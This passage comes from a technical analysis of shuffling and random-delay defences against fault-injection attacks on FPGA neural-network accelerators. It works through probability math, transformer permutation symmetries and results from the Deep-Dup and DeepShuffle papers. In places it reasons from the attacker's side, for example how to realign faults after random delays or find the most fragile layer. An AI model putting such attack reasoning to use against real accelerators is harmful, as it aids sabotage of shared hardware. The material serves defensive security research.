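The other option is to scramble the individual packages and have the accelerator put them back in order. Rakin and colleagues considered this in *Deep-Dup*, before DeepShuffle, and pointed out that if the order changes with every transmission, each package needs extra header information so that the receiver can restore the sequence.

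These headers would add about one-eighth to the data transferred for the earlier example of a layer with 256 input and 256 output channels. Its weights would fill 36,864 packages of sixteen weights each, so every 128-bit package would need a 16-bit number. The accelerator would also need circuitry to read the number and write the package to the right place in the buffer. Sender and receiver could avoid the headers by generating the same random order from a shared secret, but the receiver would still have to sort the packages. Rakin and colleagues cite earlier work in which random shuffling used up to nine times as much energy and reduced throughput by a factor of 3.7.

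Channel shuffling avoids the sorting because the receiver doesn't have to restore the original order, but the defender must know how the layers connect and handle every connection correctly. Package shuffling doesn't depend on the network's structure. It could also cover the first layer's inputs and the last layer's outputs, and separate weights that channel shuffling keeps together. For the layer in the example, it allows 36,864! orders, compared with 256! × 256! for channel shuffling. A defender who can change the accelerator might reasonably prefer package shuffling, while DeepShuffle suits someone who has to work with an existing design.

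### Which parts of a transformer can move?

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer reads these lists, together called the residual stream, and adds its results to them. A layer contains an attention block, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Several groups have worked out which parts can change order without affecting the output, mostly to compare or merge separately trained models.

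The feed-forward block is the easiest case. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write it as

$$FF(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

and show that the following replacements leave it unchanged:

$$W_1' = P W_1, \qquad b_1' = P b_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 P^{\top}$$

Here $P$ is a permutation matrix. Multiplying a list by $P$ reorders it, and multiplying the result by $P^{\top}$ restores the original order. This is the same reordering as in the three-unit network, on a larger scale. Each feed-forward block can be permuted independently of the others, according to *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025).

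Attention blocks contain several heads that work in parallel. Each head has query and key weights, which determine how strongly one token draws on another, and value and output weights, which determine what information passes between them. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write the block as a sum over heads:

$$MHA(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_{Q,i}\,(X W_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) X W_{V,i}\, W_{O,i}$$

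$X$ contains the tokens' lists, $h$ is the number of heads, $d_h$ is the size of each head, and softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to one. The heads can come in any order because the block adds up their results, but each head's four sets of weights must move together.

A defender can also reorder the numbers inside a head, applying one reordering to both the queries and keys and another to both the values and output weights. Li and Shen caution that position encodings can restrict this. RoPE, a common way to encode each token's position in the text, rotates fixed pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, so a defender couldn't reorder those numbers freely.

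The defender has much less freedom to reorder the residual stream. In a ResNet, the convolutions on some shortcuts allow the defender to start again with a new permutation. A standard transformer has no such breaks, and every layer adds to the same lists. *GradMetaNet* (2025) therefore assigns one shared permutation to all the parts that these additions connect. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives the detailed rules. A defender who reorders the residual stream must also reorder all the weights that read from it or write to it, from the table that converts tokens into numbers to the layer that produces the final scores. The same applies to the biases that the layers add to the stream and the scale factors of the normalisation steps.

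Sweeney tested random reorderings on seven transformers, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and combined them with sign flips in the five models whose normalisation allowed it. The final scores changed by at most 0.000128, which is consistent with floating-point rounding. In a control test, Sweeney added two sets of biases to the small model TinyLlama but left them untransformed, and the scores changed by as much as 10.1.

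Sign flips and the rotations that Li and Shen also describe would be less convenient for a transfer defence because they change the weights' values, so a defender couldn't produce them by rearranging pointers. Rotated 8-bit weights would also no longer be whole numbers.

A language model generates text one token at a time, and an accelerator that can't hold all the weights must fetch them again for each token. The model normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Reordering the feed-forward units or the residual stream doesn't affect those keys and values, so a defender could choose new permutations for them at every token. Reordering the heads would require reordering the cache to match.

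Shuffling a transformer's weight transfers is thus mathematically possible, but no published defence seems to do it. Luo and colleagues left BERT, an early transformer for language, and larger language models to future work. They expected DeepShuffle to need further optimisation for these models, and noted that nobody had demonstrated the *Deep-Dup* attack on a large language model either.

Other researchers have shuffled transformers for different purposes. *Weights Shuffling for Improving DPSGD in Transformer-based Models* (2024) uses random permutations of the weights to support a training method that adds noise to protect private data. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that show a customer the network's intermediate results in shuffled order, and reports that the shuffling hid the weights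 less well than its designers had claimed. The defences most similar to a transfer defence address flipped bits in stored weights. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) presents one for language models that requires no training. It also mentions earlier work on attacks against word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, which discussed randomising their layout.

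## How much protection should random order or timing give?

Shuffling changes which weights a fault damages, though an attacker can still cause the fault in a slot of her choice. The protection therefore depends on how many channels might occupy that slot, how many of them matter, and whether what she learns from one attempt still holds at the next.

### The chance of a hit

Suppose that a layer has $n$ channels, that each takes up one slot, and that the network fails only if a fault damages one critical channel. For every inference, the defender picks one of the $n!$ possible orders at random. The critical channel occupies the attacked slot in $(n-1)!$ of them, since the other channels can then come in any order. The chance of a hit is

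$$\frac{(n-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}$$

With 64 channels, the attacker succeeds one time in 64, or 1.6% of the time, whichever slot she picks.

Luo and colleagues give the size of the search space as numbers such as 64! and 512!. An attacker who had to guess a complete order would face numbers this large, but a fault attacker only needs the right channel to be in one slot. If all orders of 64 channels are equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 64. The defender could achieve the same chance with just 64 orders, by keeping the channels in their usual sequence and starting from a random one each time.

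More possible orders do help if the attacker needs a particular combination. Suppose she must damage two particular channels in the same inference and can cause two faults. She succeeds once in 2,016 attempts against a full shuffle, because there are 2,016 ways to choose two slots out of 64. The channels keep their spacing if only the starting point is random, so she can place her faults the right distance apart and succeed at least once in 64 attempts.

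She has a much easier task if damage to any of several channels will do. With $m$ critical channels and $f$ faults in different slots, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{f}\Big/\binom{n}{f}$$

If 4 of the 64 channels are critical and the attacker causes 10 faults, she has a 50% chance of hitting at least one critical channel. Shuffling therefore protects a network least when a large share of its channels are critical. It also protects less if the defender moves channels in blocks. With groups of 16 in a 64-channel layer, the attacker would hit the critical group a quarter of the time.

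### Guessing and learning

An attacker who knows nothing about the network can try the slots of a fixed order one at a time, and on average she finds the critical channel after $(n+1)/2$ tries, or 32.5 for 64 channels. If the defender reshuffles the order before every try, she can't eliminate the slots she has already tried, and the average rises to $n$, or 64, which is slightly less than double.

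In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) show that re-randomising can add little to software defences such as address space layout randomisation. They cite an attack on a web server that guessed the location of a program library in about 216 seconds on average. Choosing a new location after every guess would have raised that average to about seven minutes at most. They also note that re-randomising doesn't help against an attack that doesn't depend on the randomised property. On an FPGA, shuffling the order of the weights therefore wouldn't stop a tenant who only wants to crash the board.

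In their model, however, a single success compromises the server, whereas a duplication fault lasts for only one inference. Against a fixed order, the attacker can keep using a slot once she has found it. If her faults never failed, she could spoil nearly all of the next 10,000 inferences. With reshuffling, the same slot would work for about 156 of them. Reshuffling therefore helps by much more than a factor of two against an attacker who wants lasting damage, even if she only guesses.

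Evans and colleagues found larger gains against attacks that build up knowledge in steps. In their example, the attacker has to discover a four-byte key one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, and she can tell when she has found the right one. A fixed key takes her at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes. If the defender replaces the key after every $m$ probes, she must find all four bytes before the next change. For $m$ up to 256, the assumptions of the model give her a chance of

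$$\binom{m}{4}\Big/256^4$$

in each period between changes. This is about 0.09% if the key changes every 100 probes and one in 4.3 billion if it changes every four. Evans and colleagues considered a change every 100 probes ineffective, since a persistent attacker would eventually get through. By the formula, she would have a 90% chance of success after roughly 250,000 probes.

The attacker's search in *Deep-Dup* also builds on earlier results, but DeepShuffle can change the order after every inference, so she gets only one probe of each order. Luo and colleagues explain that the loss she records is then no longer tied to a fixed position. She may combine the positions of two promising slots to propose a third, but by then the channels in all three have changed.

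Repeating the trials doesn't solve this problem. Let $\ell_c$ be the increase in the network's loss when a fault damages channel $c$. In a fixed order, slot $k$ always produces the increase for the same channel. Under fresh random orders, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{increase from slot } k] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} \ell_c$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $k$, so all the slots in the layer are equally good on average, and one does better than the others only by chance.

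Luck may also matter less than it first seems. In the experiments on small images, Luo and colleagues' attacker scored each candidate on 128 pictures, which the accelerator processed one at a time with a new order for each. Each score was therefore an average over 128 orders. If the orders are independent, chance differences between slots are about 11 times smaller than with one picture.

### One fault, six orders

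The three-unit network from the previous section shows what a fault can do when the order changes. Its units have the weights a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), and the correct output for the input (1, 2) is 3. Suppose each unit's weights form one package, and the attacker always replaces the third package with a copy of the second. The second layer's weights follow the new order and arrive undamaged.

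| Order | Lost package | Copy in its place | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c | b | 2 |
| b, a, c | c | a | 1 |
| c, a, b | b | a | 4 |
| a, c, b | b | c | 2 |
| c, b, a | a | b | 5 |
| b, c, a | a | c | 7 |

In the last row, unit a has received c's weights, so it produces 3 instead of 1. The second layer multiplies this by a's output weight of 2, so the total is 2×3 − 1×2 + 1×3 = 7.

Shuffling takes away the attacker's control over the error but doesn't protect the answer, since all six outputs are wrong. If she wants an output of 7, she gets it one time in six, whereas with the fixed order b, c, a she would get it every time. Attacking the middle slot doesn't improve her odds, because it gives the same six outputs, matched to different orders. In a larger network, many of the faults that shuffling sends to random channels would probably do no visible harm.

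The chance here is one in six rather than one in three, because the output depends on both the package that goes missing and the one that replaces it. With $n$ packages, a particular pair comes up with probability $1/(n(n-1))$, which is one in 4,032 for 64 packages. A random starting point would preserve more of the pairs. Starting the sequence a, b, c at a random unit gives an output of 2, 7 or 4, so the attacker would get the 7 she wants one time in three.

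The original order a, b, c would never have produced a 7, since a fault in the last slot gives 2 and one in the middle slot gives 4. Shuffling occasionally allows an error that the fixed order ruled out. In a more general mathematical model, Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, also found settings that made the protected system less secure. If a network's fixed order happens to be harmless, shuffling it would reduce protection, but the defender would have trouble knowing that in advance, and a different attack might exploit another weakness in that order.

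### What the attacker can still learn

DeepShuffle leaves the layers in sequence, so an attacker can cause faults at random places within one layer's part of the stream, average the damage over many inferences, and repeat this for each layer. She would learn which layer is most fragile, but not which of its channels. This is an inference from the design, and Luo and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

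It might not take long. Suppose that faults in two layers raise the loss by $\Delta$ more in one than in the other on average, and that individual faults vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For the difference to be twice its standard error, she needs about

$$N = 2\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

inferences for each layer. If $\sigma$ were 1 and $\Delta$ were 0.4, for example, 50 would be enough. The search in *Deep-Dup* uses thousands.

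How much an attacker gains from knowing the layer depends on the network. In ResNet-20, most of the vulnerable weights that Rakin and colleagues found were in three layers, so knowing the layer would help her considerably. In a wide layer with only one critical channel, she would still have to rely on a 1-in-$n$ chance.

The fixed order of classes in the last layer could also help an attacker. If an accelerator, unlike VTA, loads that layer's weights in the usual way, she could learn which slots affect the score for a class such as ostriches, even though the inputs to that score arrive in a different order each time.

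Rakin and colleagues had already warned that a search with enough trials could estimate the effect of the randomness and do better than chance. Their search did more damage than random faults even when they reshuffled the packages before every transmission. It may have learned about the layers, but they didn't examine the cause.

A defender could hide the layers by mixing packages from the whole network. The accelerator would then have to receive and store almost all of them before it had a complete first layer. A network that fits in a buffer that large could often stay on the chip permanently.

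### Random delays

A defender can change when the transfers happen instead of their order. Rakin et al. and Luo et al. tested only changes of order. The experience with timing described here comes from cryptography, where designers have long used random delays to protect smart cards and other small devices.

Suppose that the defender holds back the stream by a random number of slots from 0 to $D-1$, all equally likely. An attacker who strikes at a fixed time within that range hits a one-slot target with probability $1/D$. The average delay is

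$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + (D-1)}{D} = \frac{D-1}{2}$$

To match the 1-in-64 chance of a 64-channel shuffle, the defender needs $D = 64$, which gives an average delay of 31.5 slots. In Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-50 accelerator, the logic around the arithmetic units ran at 150 MHz. At one package per clock tick, the average delay would be about 0.2 microseconds in an inference of 588 milliseconds.

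This looks almost free, but few targets are one slot wide. If any fault in a run of $w$ slots will do, the attacker's best chance is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{w}{D}\right)$$

In the earlier example of a layer with 256 input and 256 output channels, each output channel has 2,304 weights, which fill 144 packages. If these packages arrive together and a fault in any one of them is enough to do the damage, a 64-slot random delay offers no protection, because the attacker can aim at a slot that the channel always covers. Reducing the attacker's chance of hitting the channel to 1 in 64 would require a range of 9,216 slots and an average delay of about 31 microseconds. Hiding the whole layer would require a range much longer than its 36,864 packages.

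Tunstall and Benoit (2007), in *Efficient Use of Random Delays in Embedded Software*, describe a similar limit in cryptography. Random delays were unlikely to hinder one early attack on RSA encryption because its target took so long to run. For shorter targets, they say, the attacker has to keep injecting faults at a likely moment until one coincides with the target operation. They call random delays a mild countermeasure that can't prevent an attack but can make it too slow to be practical.

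### Finding the start again

A delay before the transfer works only if the attacker times her fault from something that the delay doesn't also move. Suppose that the transfer normally starts at time $s$ and the target arrives at time $t$. If both move by a random amount $\delta$, the gap between them is

$$(t + \delta) - (s + \delta) = t - s$$

An attacker who can sense the start of the transfer only has to wait for the usual interval.

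Rakin and colleagues' attacker could use her voltage sensor to realign her faults after random delays. She times the faults with a stored pattern of ones and zeros that switches her power-drawing circuits on and off. She could restart this pattern whenever the sensor detects a new layer's weights, so that delays from earlier layers would no longer affect her timing. Rakin and colleagues didn't test this against random delays.

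Channel shuffling doesn't have this weakness, because an attacker who senses the start can work out which slot is passing but not which channel is in it.

Tunstall and Benoit report that attackers can synchronise their attacks on smart cards with visible events, such as a signal to the card reader or a write to memory. They recommend a large random delay immediately after such events. On an accelerator, the equivalent would be a delay between the first sign of a transfer and the arrival of the first weights, or several delays spread through the transfer.

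Several short delays are less efficient than one long one, because they tend to average out. If the defender adds $r$ independent delays, each from 0 to $D-1$, the total has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{r(D-1)}{2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{r(D^2-1)}{12}}$$

The average time lost grows in proportion to the number of delays, $r$, but the spread grows only with its square root. Ten delays with $D = 64$ add 315 slots on average. The total can be anything from 0 to 630, but values near 315 are the most common, so an attacker who aims there hits a one-slot target about once in 146 tries. One uniform delay with the same average would reduce her chance to one in 631. Defenders still use several delays because an attacker who gets past a single long one faces no further uncertainty.

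To make the total delay vary more, Tunstall and Benoit made very short and very long delays more likely than medium ones. Compared with uniform delays, one of their settings increased the standard deviation by 32.5% and reduced the average time lost by 19.7%. But the same setting would make a single delay zero 5.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a uniform choice among 256 values. An attacker who could isolate one delay and bet on it being zero would therefore succeed more than 13 times as often.

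Random delay schemes have proved difficult to design. In 2009, Coron and Kizhvatov proposed a new one in *An Efficient Method for Random Delay Generation in Embedded Software*. They tested it against practical side-channel attacks on an 8-bit device and reported that it was much more secure than its predecessors. In *Analysis and Improvement of the Random Delay Countermeasure of CHES 2009*, they found that it was less secure than they had claimed and proposed a replacement.

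### Dummy transfers and varying clocks

An attacker's sensor might also detect a pause in the middle of a transfer. The defender can fill the pause with dummy packages, which the accelerator receives and discards. These would help only if their sensor readings were indistinguishable from those of real weights.

If the defender inserts a dummy before each real package with probability $q$, the traffic grows by a fraction $q$, and real package number $j$ moves back by $jq$ slots on average. The standard deviation of this shift is

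$$\sqrt{j\,q(1-q)}$$

With 10% extra traffic, the position of the millionth package has a standard deviation of 300 slots, and the attacker's best guess is right about 0.13% of the time. For the hundredth package, the standard deviation is only 3 slots, and her best guess is right 13% of the time. The beginning of the stream therefore gets the least protection, although in ResNet-20 it is one of the places that need it most. If the attacker can detect where each layer starts, she can restart her count there, which leaves the first packages of every layer similarly exposed.

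Dummy operations can add a lot of running time when the defender needs many of them. Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues shuffled the operations of AES, a widely used cipher, on a small processor (*Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*). The part of the cipher that prepares the keys had only four operations that could change places, so they ran three dummy copies of that part alongside the real one to make 16. Key preparation added 7,900 clock cycles to the shuffled cipher, compared with 807 to the unprotected version.

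A third way to vary the timing is to vary the clock. Tunstall and Benoit mention chips that insert idle clock cycles at random or run on an unstable internal clock, and expect both to make realignment considerably harder. On an accelerator, the clock speed would have to change during inferences as well as between them. Otherwise the attacker could measure how long the first layer's weights took to arrive and rescale the rest of her schedule.

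The clock can't go faster than the circuit allows, so varying it means running more slowly on average. Luo and colleagues found that VTA worked at up to 450 MHz on their board, but ran it at 400 MHz to leave a margin. Varying the clock evenly between 360 and 400 MHz would slow the transfers by about 5%. The slower stretches would also give a package delayed by a voltage drop more time to arrive.

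Random timing and random order can also be combined, but Evans and colleagues explain that two defences multiply the attacker's work only if she has to defeat both at once. If a layer is fully shuffled, the critical channel is equally likely to be in any slot, so a short delay that leaves the fault inside the same layer adds no protection. The delay helps only if it is long enough to make the fault miss the layer.

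If the random delay were drawn from a range ten times as long as the 256-channel layer takes to run, the attacker would hit the layer at most one time in ten, and the critical output channel one time in 2,560. The delay would average about 1.2 milliseconds. If she can sense when the layer starts, her chance of hitting that channel goes back up to one in 256.

### Keeping the order secret

All of these chances assume that the attacker doesn't know the random choice. If she knows the weights and the shuffling method but not the random numbers, she can work out in advance which layers and channels are worth hitting, though not which slot a channel will occupy. Rakin and colleagues expected reshuffling to fail against a white-box attacker because she knows how the accelerator sends its data, but this holds only if she also knows each new order.

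Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues compared a full shuffle of 16 AES operations, which has 16! (about 21 trillion) possible orders, with a random starting point, which has only 16. A common evaluation method rates the two defences equally, and the chance of hitting a single slot is also the same for both. But when power readings leak some information about the order, an attacker can easily check 16 starting points but can't check trillions of orders. In their experiment, the version with a random starting point could be as easy to attack as an unprotected device.

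Some of the leaks came from the processor's handling of the random order. Less obvious ones came from the 16 registers that held the data, whose slightly different patterns of power use revealed the operation in progress. A defender also has to generate the orders without bias, or some channels will appear in certain slots with probability above $1/n$. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues used a fast method with a slight bias, and calculated that the bias revealed less than even a small power leak would.

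If an attacker could recognise one channel as it arrived, a random starting point would reveal the positions of all the others, while a full shuffle would leave the other 63 unknown. For an accelerator, this is a better argument for full permutations than the number of possible orders (64!). The attacker would have to use what she had learned later in the same inference, before the order changed. Luo and colleagues did not test an attacker who could read any part of the order.

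## How well has shuffling worked in tests, including against attackers who adapt?

Rakin and colleagues ran the first test of shuffling on ResNet-20, the smallest network in *Deep-Dup*. They tried two forms of package shuffling, one that rearranged the packages once and kept the new order, and one that drew a new random order before every transmission. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.77% before each attack.

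| Transfer order | How the attacker chose the faults | Faults | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Search | 28 | 10.94% |
| Rearranged once | Search | 26 | 11.0% |
| New order every time | Search | 180 | 53.3% |
| Usual | At random | 180 | 87.9% |

Rearranging the packages once gave no protection. Repeatedly changing their order made the attack much harder, and the network's accuracy was still about 50% after more than six times as many faults. But the attacker's search still did far better than chance, lowering accuracy by 37.5 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for random faults.

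The test was brief, and Rakin and colleagues don't report whether packages could move from one layer to another, how many times they repeated the attack, or what happened after 180 faults. They describe the attacker as black-box, but without the defence the attack took 28 faults, the same number as their white-box attack on ResNet-20, so the results may come from their simulator. They also didn't build a receiver that puts the packages back in order, so they couldn't measure how much overhead this form of shuffling would add.

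### DeepShuffle against the original search

Luo and colleagues tested channel shuffling much more thoroughly. They used a ZCU104, the same FPGA board model as in *Deep-Dup*, and ran the networks on VTA, the open-source accelerator. DeepShuffle chose new channel orders before every inference. The attacker scored each candidate slot on 128 CIFAR-10 or 64 ImageNet images, and gave up after 1,000 rounds if the network still worked.

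Her search size was only 5, compared with 100 for black-box attacks and 500 or 1,000 for white-box attacks in *Deep-Dup*. An attacker using a small search size considers few slots in each round, and so tends to pick weaker ones and need more rounds.

| Network | Accuracy before | After, no defence | Rounds | After, with DeepShuffle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.13% | 11.98% | 241 | 72.8% | 1,000 |
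| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 11.8% | 68 | 11.8% | 456 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.5% | 0.22% | 213 | 6.84% | 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.78% | 0.52% | 374 | 60.7% | 1,000 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 71.13% | 0.13% | 2 | 1.88% | 20 |

The number of rounds is also the number of faults the attacker tries to cause in each inference.

VGG-11 and ResNet-50 held up well, losing 17 and 15 points of accuracy to 1,000 faults, and both would still be of some use. ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 failed almost completely, though the attacker needed 6.7 times as many faults for ResNet-20 and 10 times as many for MobileNetV2, which was still only 20 faults. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepShuffle can't fully defend such compact networks.

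The researchers count ResNet-18 among the successes because 1,000 rounds of attack didn't reduce its accuracy to the level that 213 rounds reached without the defence. This is generous, since its accuracy still fell from about 70% to 7%, which is better than guessing but too low to be useful.

In a second experiment on ResNet-18, Luo and colleagues repeated the attack 20 times and tracked how the average accuracy fell. After about 400 rounds, the defended network's top guess was correct about 35% of the time, and the correct answer was among its top five guesses about 60% of the time. For the undefended network, these figures had fallen to 0.22% and 0.84% after 200 rounds. The results varied most between 100 and 300 rounds, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the protection "converges" beyond 300. If "converges" means that the accuracy settles, the 6.84% at 1,000 rounds contradicts this,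 because the attacker can keep adding slots and the network keeps getting worse.

That also makes the figures for VGG-11 and ResNet-50 hard to interpret as limits, because they show only the state of the two networks when the attacker stopped.

The paper also gives the share of weights that each attack changed, such as 0.0091% for 1,000 rounds on ResNet-18. Each percentage is the number of rounds divided by the number of weights. This counts one changed weight per fault, although a package on a wide connection would hold several weights. The figure of 0.0168% for 456 rounds on ResNet-20 is too low by a factor of ten and should be about 0.17%.

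### Targeted attacks and speech

DeepShuffle did better against targeted attacks. Luo and colleagues had the attacker try to make the two CIFAR-10 networks misclassify ships.

| Network | Ships before | No defence: rounds | Ships after | All classes after | DeepShuffle: rounds | Ships after | All classes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 93.2% | 434 | 1.80% | 51.63% | 1,000 | 95.00% | 88.58% |
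| ResNet-20 | 93.0% | 188 | 1.88% | 27.5% | 1,000 | 69.75% | 72.6% |

With the defence, VGG-11 recognised slightly more ships after the attack than before it. Errors in random places can push pictures towards a class as well as away from it, so a small rise isn't surprising. ResNet-20 lost a quarter of its accuracy on ships and a fifth of its accuracy overall, which suggests the attacker was damaging the network in general and could mostly no longer single out ships.

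The paper gives the search size for this test as 5, but the number of inferences it reports fits a search size of 20. It also says ResNet-20's accuracy on the target class, ships, is no less than 72%, but its results show 69.75%. The 72% is roughly the accuracy across all classes.

Luo and colleagues' main claim in the abstract is that DeepShuffle improved accuracy by about 93% even after the attacker increased her effort 2.3 times. Both figures are correct, but they come from the targeted attack on VGG-11, the best result in the paper. The 93 is the difference in percentage points between 95.00% and 1.80%, and the 2.3 is 1,000 rounds divided by 434. The corresponding gain for the untargeted attack on VGG-11 was 61 points. ResNet-20 reached the same accuracy with and without the defence, so DeepShuffle only delayed the attack.

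The results were similar for sound. Luo and colleagues used a search size of 10 to attack M5, a network that sorts short recordings of spoken words into 35 classes. Shuffling made the attack take about seven times as many rounds, 351 instead of 49, but accuracy still fell from 84% to 3%, which is what guessing would achieve.

### One layer at a time

To find out where the protection comes from, Luo and colleagues attacked each of ResNet-20's 19 convolution layers separately, for up to 400 rounds. Without the defence, the attacker could ruin the network through almost any layer. This took only about 30 rounds through the seventh or nineteenth layer, the two weakest, and 74 through the first. The tenth layer was the most resistant, with accuracy still at 14% after 400 rounds.

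Shuffling helped in every layer, but by very different amounts. When the attacker concentrated on one of layers 10 to 18, the defended network's accuracy was still at least 60% after 400 rounds. When she concentrated on the first layer, accuracy fell to a little over 20%. Luo and colleagues explain that the later layers have many more weights, which makes them more tolerant of errors.

The fixed sequence of layers may let an attacker learn which layer is most fragile. She would then do best to target a layer that shuffling protects poorly. In the main tests, the search could spread its faults over all the layers.

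Luo and colleagues also examined the second convolution layer of ResNet-18 as it processed a picture of a wolf. The faults brightened or darkened some of its 64 output channels, erased features from others, and created features that weren't in the picture. They scored the similarity of the layer's outputs before and after attacks, with 1 meaning identical. After nearly 80 rounds, the score was about 0.90 without shuffling and about 0.95 with it, so shuffling roughly halved the distortion. The attacker targeted only this layer, which she couldn't do as precisely in a black-box attack.

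### What the search costs the attacker

Luo and colleagues argue that accuracy alone doesn't show how well the defence works, because the attacker also has to pay for her search. They measure this cost in profiling inferences:

$$P = z \times M \times R \times \frac{S}{B}$$

Here $z$ is the search size, $M$ is the number of variants she tries per candidate, $R$ is the number of rounds, $S$ is the number of pictures she uses to score a variant, and $B$ is the number of pictures the accelerator processes at once. In all tests, $M$ was 4 and $B$ was 1.

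For the undefended ResNet-18, this gives 5 × 4 × 213 × 64 = 272,640 inferences. VTA takes half a second per inference, so the search would take about 1.6 days. With DeepShuffle, 1,000 rounds come to 1,280,000 inferences, or about 7.4 days. ResNet-50 takes 1.3 seconds per inference, so its search would grow from about 7 days to 19 with DeepShuffle. The true figures should be about a quarter higher, because the formula leaves out the first scoring of the $z$ starting candidates in each round.

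Needing a week is an obstacle for an attacker who has to share a chip with her victim the whole time. The attack would also be conspicuous, because she would have to submit the same 64 pictures 20,000 times each to complete 1,000 rounds.

However, an accelerator that classified a picture in 10 milliseconds would finish 1,280,000 inferences in under four hours. If it processed all 64 pictures as a batch, loading each layer's weights once, the attacker could score a variant in a single run. The attack would then need 20,000 runs for 1,000 rounds, although each run would take longer.

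Some of the results probably come from simulation. By the same arithmetic, the 20 repeated attacks on ResNet-18, at 400 rounds each, would have required over ten million inferences, or 59 days on one board. The layer-by-layer test also includes ResNet-20's first convolution layer, which VTA normally doesn't run on the FPGA. Luo and colleagues describe a hardware prototype but don't separate measurements on the board from simulated ones.

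### What shuffling costs the defender

The defender's costs are low on VTA. Luo and colleagues measured the extra time for four networks of increasing depth.

| Network | Convolution layers | Inference time | Time for shuffling | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19 | 500 ms | 12.1 ms | 2.42% |
| ResNet-34 | 35 | 900 ms | 23.4 ms | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 51 | 1,300 ms | 33.6 ms | 2.58% |
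| ResNet-101 | 102 | 2,400 ms | 67.9 ms | 2.83% |

In one place, the text gives the overhead as "∼2.5×" the inference time, which would make the defence unusable. This is evidently a mistake for 2.5%.

Shuffling takes about two-thirds of a millisecond per convolution layer, however long the layer takes to compute, so its percentage overhead is small partly because VTA is slow. The accelerator in *Deep-Dup* ran ResNet-50 in 588 milliseconds, and 33.6 milliseconds of shuffling would add 5.7% to that. On an accelerator that needed only 10 milliseconds, the program would spend more time choosing orders than the accelerator spent processing the picture, unless it prepared the orders in advance or used a faster method. A faster accelerator would therefore increase the percentage overhead and also speed up the attacker's search. Luo and colleagues leave faster accelerators to future work.

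### A more patient attacker

Defences often do well against the attack they were designed for but fail once the attacker knows about them. Luo and colleagues therefore tested DeepShuffle on ResNet-20 against an attacker who knows it is running and enlarges her search in response, with no limit on the number of rounds. In every case, accuracy was between 10.5% and 12% when the attack ended.

| Search size | Rounds, no defence | Rounds, DeepShuffle | Profiling inferences, no defence | Profiling inferences, DeepShuffle |
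|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 456 | 174,080 | 1,167,360 |
| 20 | 16 | 193 | 163,840 | 1,976,320 |
| 100 | 11 | 112 | 563,200 | 5,734,400 |
| 500 | 7 | 106 | 1,792,000 | 27,136,000 |

Raising the search size from 5 to 500 cut the number of rounds the attacker needed from 456 to 106, but increased the number of inferences from 1.17 million to 27.1 million. Luo and colleagues write that the larger search would "cost the same overhead", but it takes 23 times as many inferences, which is better for the defender than they claim. A sensible attacker would probably stop at a search size of 100, because going from 100 to 500 saves six faults but takes almost five times as many inferences.

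DeepShuffle also kept its relative advantage, because the attack improved without the defence too. With DeepShuffle, the attack needed 6.7 times as many rounds as without it at a search size of 5, and 15 times as many at 500.

An attacker might accept a longer search because she only does it once, but she has to cause the faults in every inference she wants to spoil, and she may not have time for hundreds of them. To avoid crashing the chip, Rakin and colleagues kept each disturbance to 50 nanoseconds and left more than 600 nanoseconds before the next. ResNet-20's 270,000 weights would fill about 16,900 packages of sixteen. At 150 MHz and one package per clock tick, these would arrive in about 113 microseconds, which at that spacing allows roughly 170 faults. That is enough for an attack with 112 faults but not for one with 456. The actual limit could be higher, because real transfers pause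 between layers and a narrower connection takes longer. Luo and colleagues don't say whether their search left a gap between faults.

If it didn't, some of the attacks that defeated DeepShuffle may be impossible in practice, which would make the defence better than the table suggests. This doesn't apply to large networks such as ResNet-50, whose weights would take about 9.6 milliseconds to arrive under the same assumptions, leaving plenty of time for 1,000 faults.

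The larger searches also cast doubt on Luo and colleagues' claim in the abstract that DeepShuffle makes the search almost as ineffective as random faults. ResNet-20 was barely harmed by 180 random faults in *Deep-Dup*, but 106 chosen faults ruined it even with DeepShuffle running. The comparison is rough because the accelerators differ, but the gap is far too large to call the two attacks almost equally ineffective.

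Package shuffling did better on the same network, which was still 53.3% accurate after 180 faults. This may be because channel shuffling leaves more of the order fixed, so the search can learn more of it. A direct comparison on one accelerator would settle this, but nobody has published one.

The undefended results are puzzling too. At a search size of 500, seven faults were enough to ruin ResNet-20 on VTA. Rakin and colleagues needed 28 in the best of three attempts, even with a search at least as large and an accelerator that Luo and colleagues consider easier to attack. Some of the difference might be because Rakin and colleagues allowed for faults that fail, while Luo and colleagues don't report a success rate.

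### Shuffling less often

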